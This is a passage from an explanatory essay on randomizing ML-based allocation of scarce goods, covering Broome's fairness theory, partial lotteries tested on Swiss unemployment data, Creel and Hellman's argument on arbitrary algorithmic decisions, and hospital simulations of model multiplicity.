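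Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, analyse this complaint with the philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness. Broome holds that people can have claims to a scarce good, based on need or merit, for example, and that a slightly stronger claim shouldn't cancel a weaker one. If two patients need one kidney and have survival chances of 0.51 and 0.49, always choosing the first gives the other no chance of getting it. A lottery weighted by the strength of their claims would give both a chance. The philosopher Brad Hooker objects that a lottery can be very unfair when the claims are far apart, as with survival chances of 0.99 and 0.01. Jain, Creel and Wilson therefore also propose partial lotteries, which randomize only among the claims between the strongest and the weakest.

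They tested a version of this on Swiss unemployment records, using models that predict who will stay unemployed for at least a year, not who would benefit from help. The programme had places for a quarter of the people. Eleven random forests, each trained on a different random half of the training data, ranked everyone. People in the top quarter of all 11 rankings got a place, and a lottery distributed the remaining places among people whom only some of the models had put in the top quarter. The lottery allocated about 32% of the places among 15% of the people, giving them a roughly even chance on average. Of those who got a place, 64.1% stayed unemployed for a year or more, compared with 64.3% without a lottery.

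Creel and Hellman (2022) argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that a single arbitrary decision by an employer or lender usually doesn't wrong the person it affects. They call a decision arbitrary if it doesn't serve the decision-maker's own aims. A rule that serves those aims well overall isn't arbitrary just because it misjudges one applicant. In their view, even an employer who hires only people with purple shoelaces doesn't wrong the others, because employers have no general duty to act in applicants' interests.

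Hospitals do have such a duty to their patients, so the argument doesn't transfer easily to medicine. By Creel and Hellman's reasoning, though, the hospital would wrong group B by failing to give them a drug that helps, and this would be just as wrong if the hospital had a good reason for choosing estimator 1.

Creel and Hellman do object when the same exclusion recurs across a whole sector. They note that over a third of Fortune 100 companies used the same automated system to screen job candidates. If every hospital adopted estimator 1, patients in group B could not get the drug anywhere. If some adopted estimator 2, those patients could get it there, so the disagreement would help them.

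Using a variety of models may help less than this suggests. In *Allocation Multiplicity*, Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) simulated a hospital programme for patients with chronic illnesses, again with models that predict illness rather than treatment effects. In one setting, the programme had 250 places for 1,000 patients, of whom about 320 qualified. About 88% of the patients selected by a typical model qualified, so the model left out roughly 100 qualified patients. Depending on how the researchers generated the equally good models, between 10% and 30% of the qualified patients (about 32 to 96 people) were not selected by any model.

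The hospital spread the places more widely with a partial lottery. It gave three-quarters to the patients with the highest predictions and drew lots for the rest among the next 125. The share of selected patients who qualified fell by less than 1 percentage point, to 86.9%.

Jain, Wang and colleagues also compare the models' selections with every selection that would have been equally good in hindsight. There are over 3.2 million ways to choose 10 people from 25 who qualify, but a hospital can't use most of these because it doesn't know in advance who qualifies. Jain, Wang and colleagues add that the problem may also arise with treatment effects if many people have similar ones. Groups A and B are an extreme case, since everyone's effect is 2. If the hospital could treat only half of them, choosing by lottery would not reduce the total benefit.
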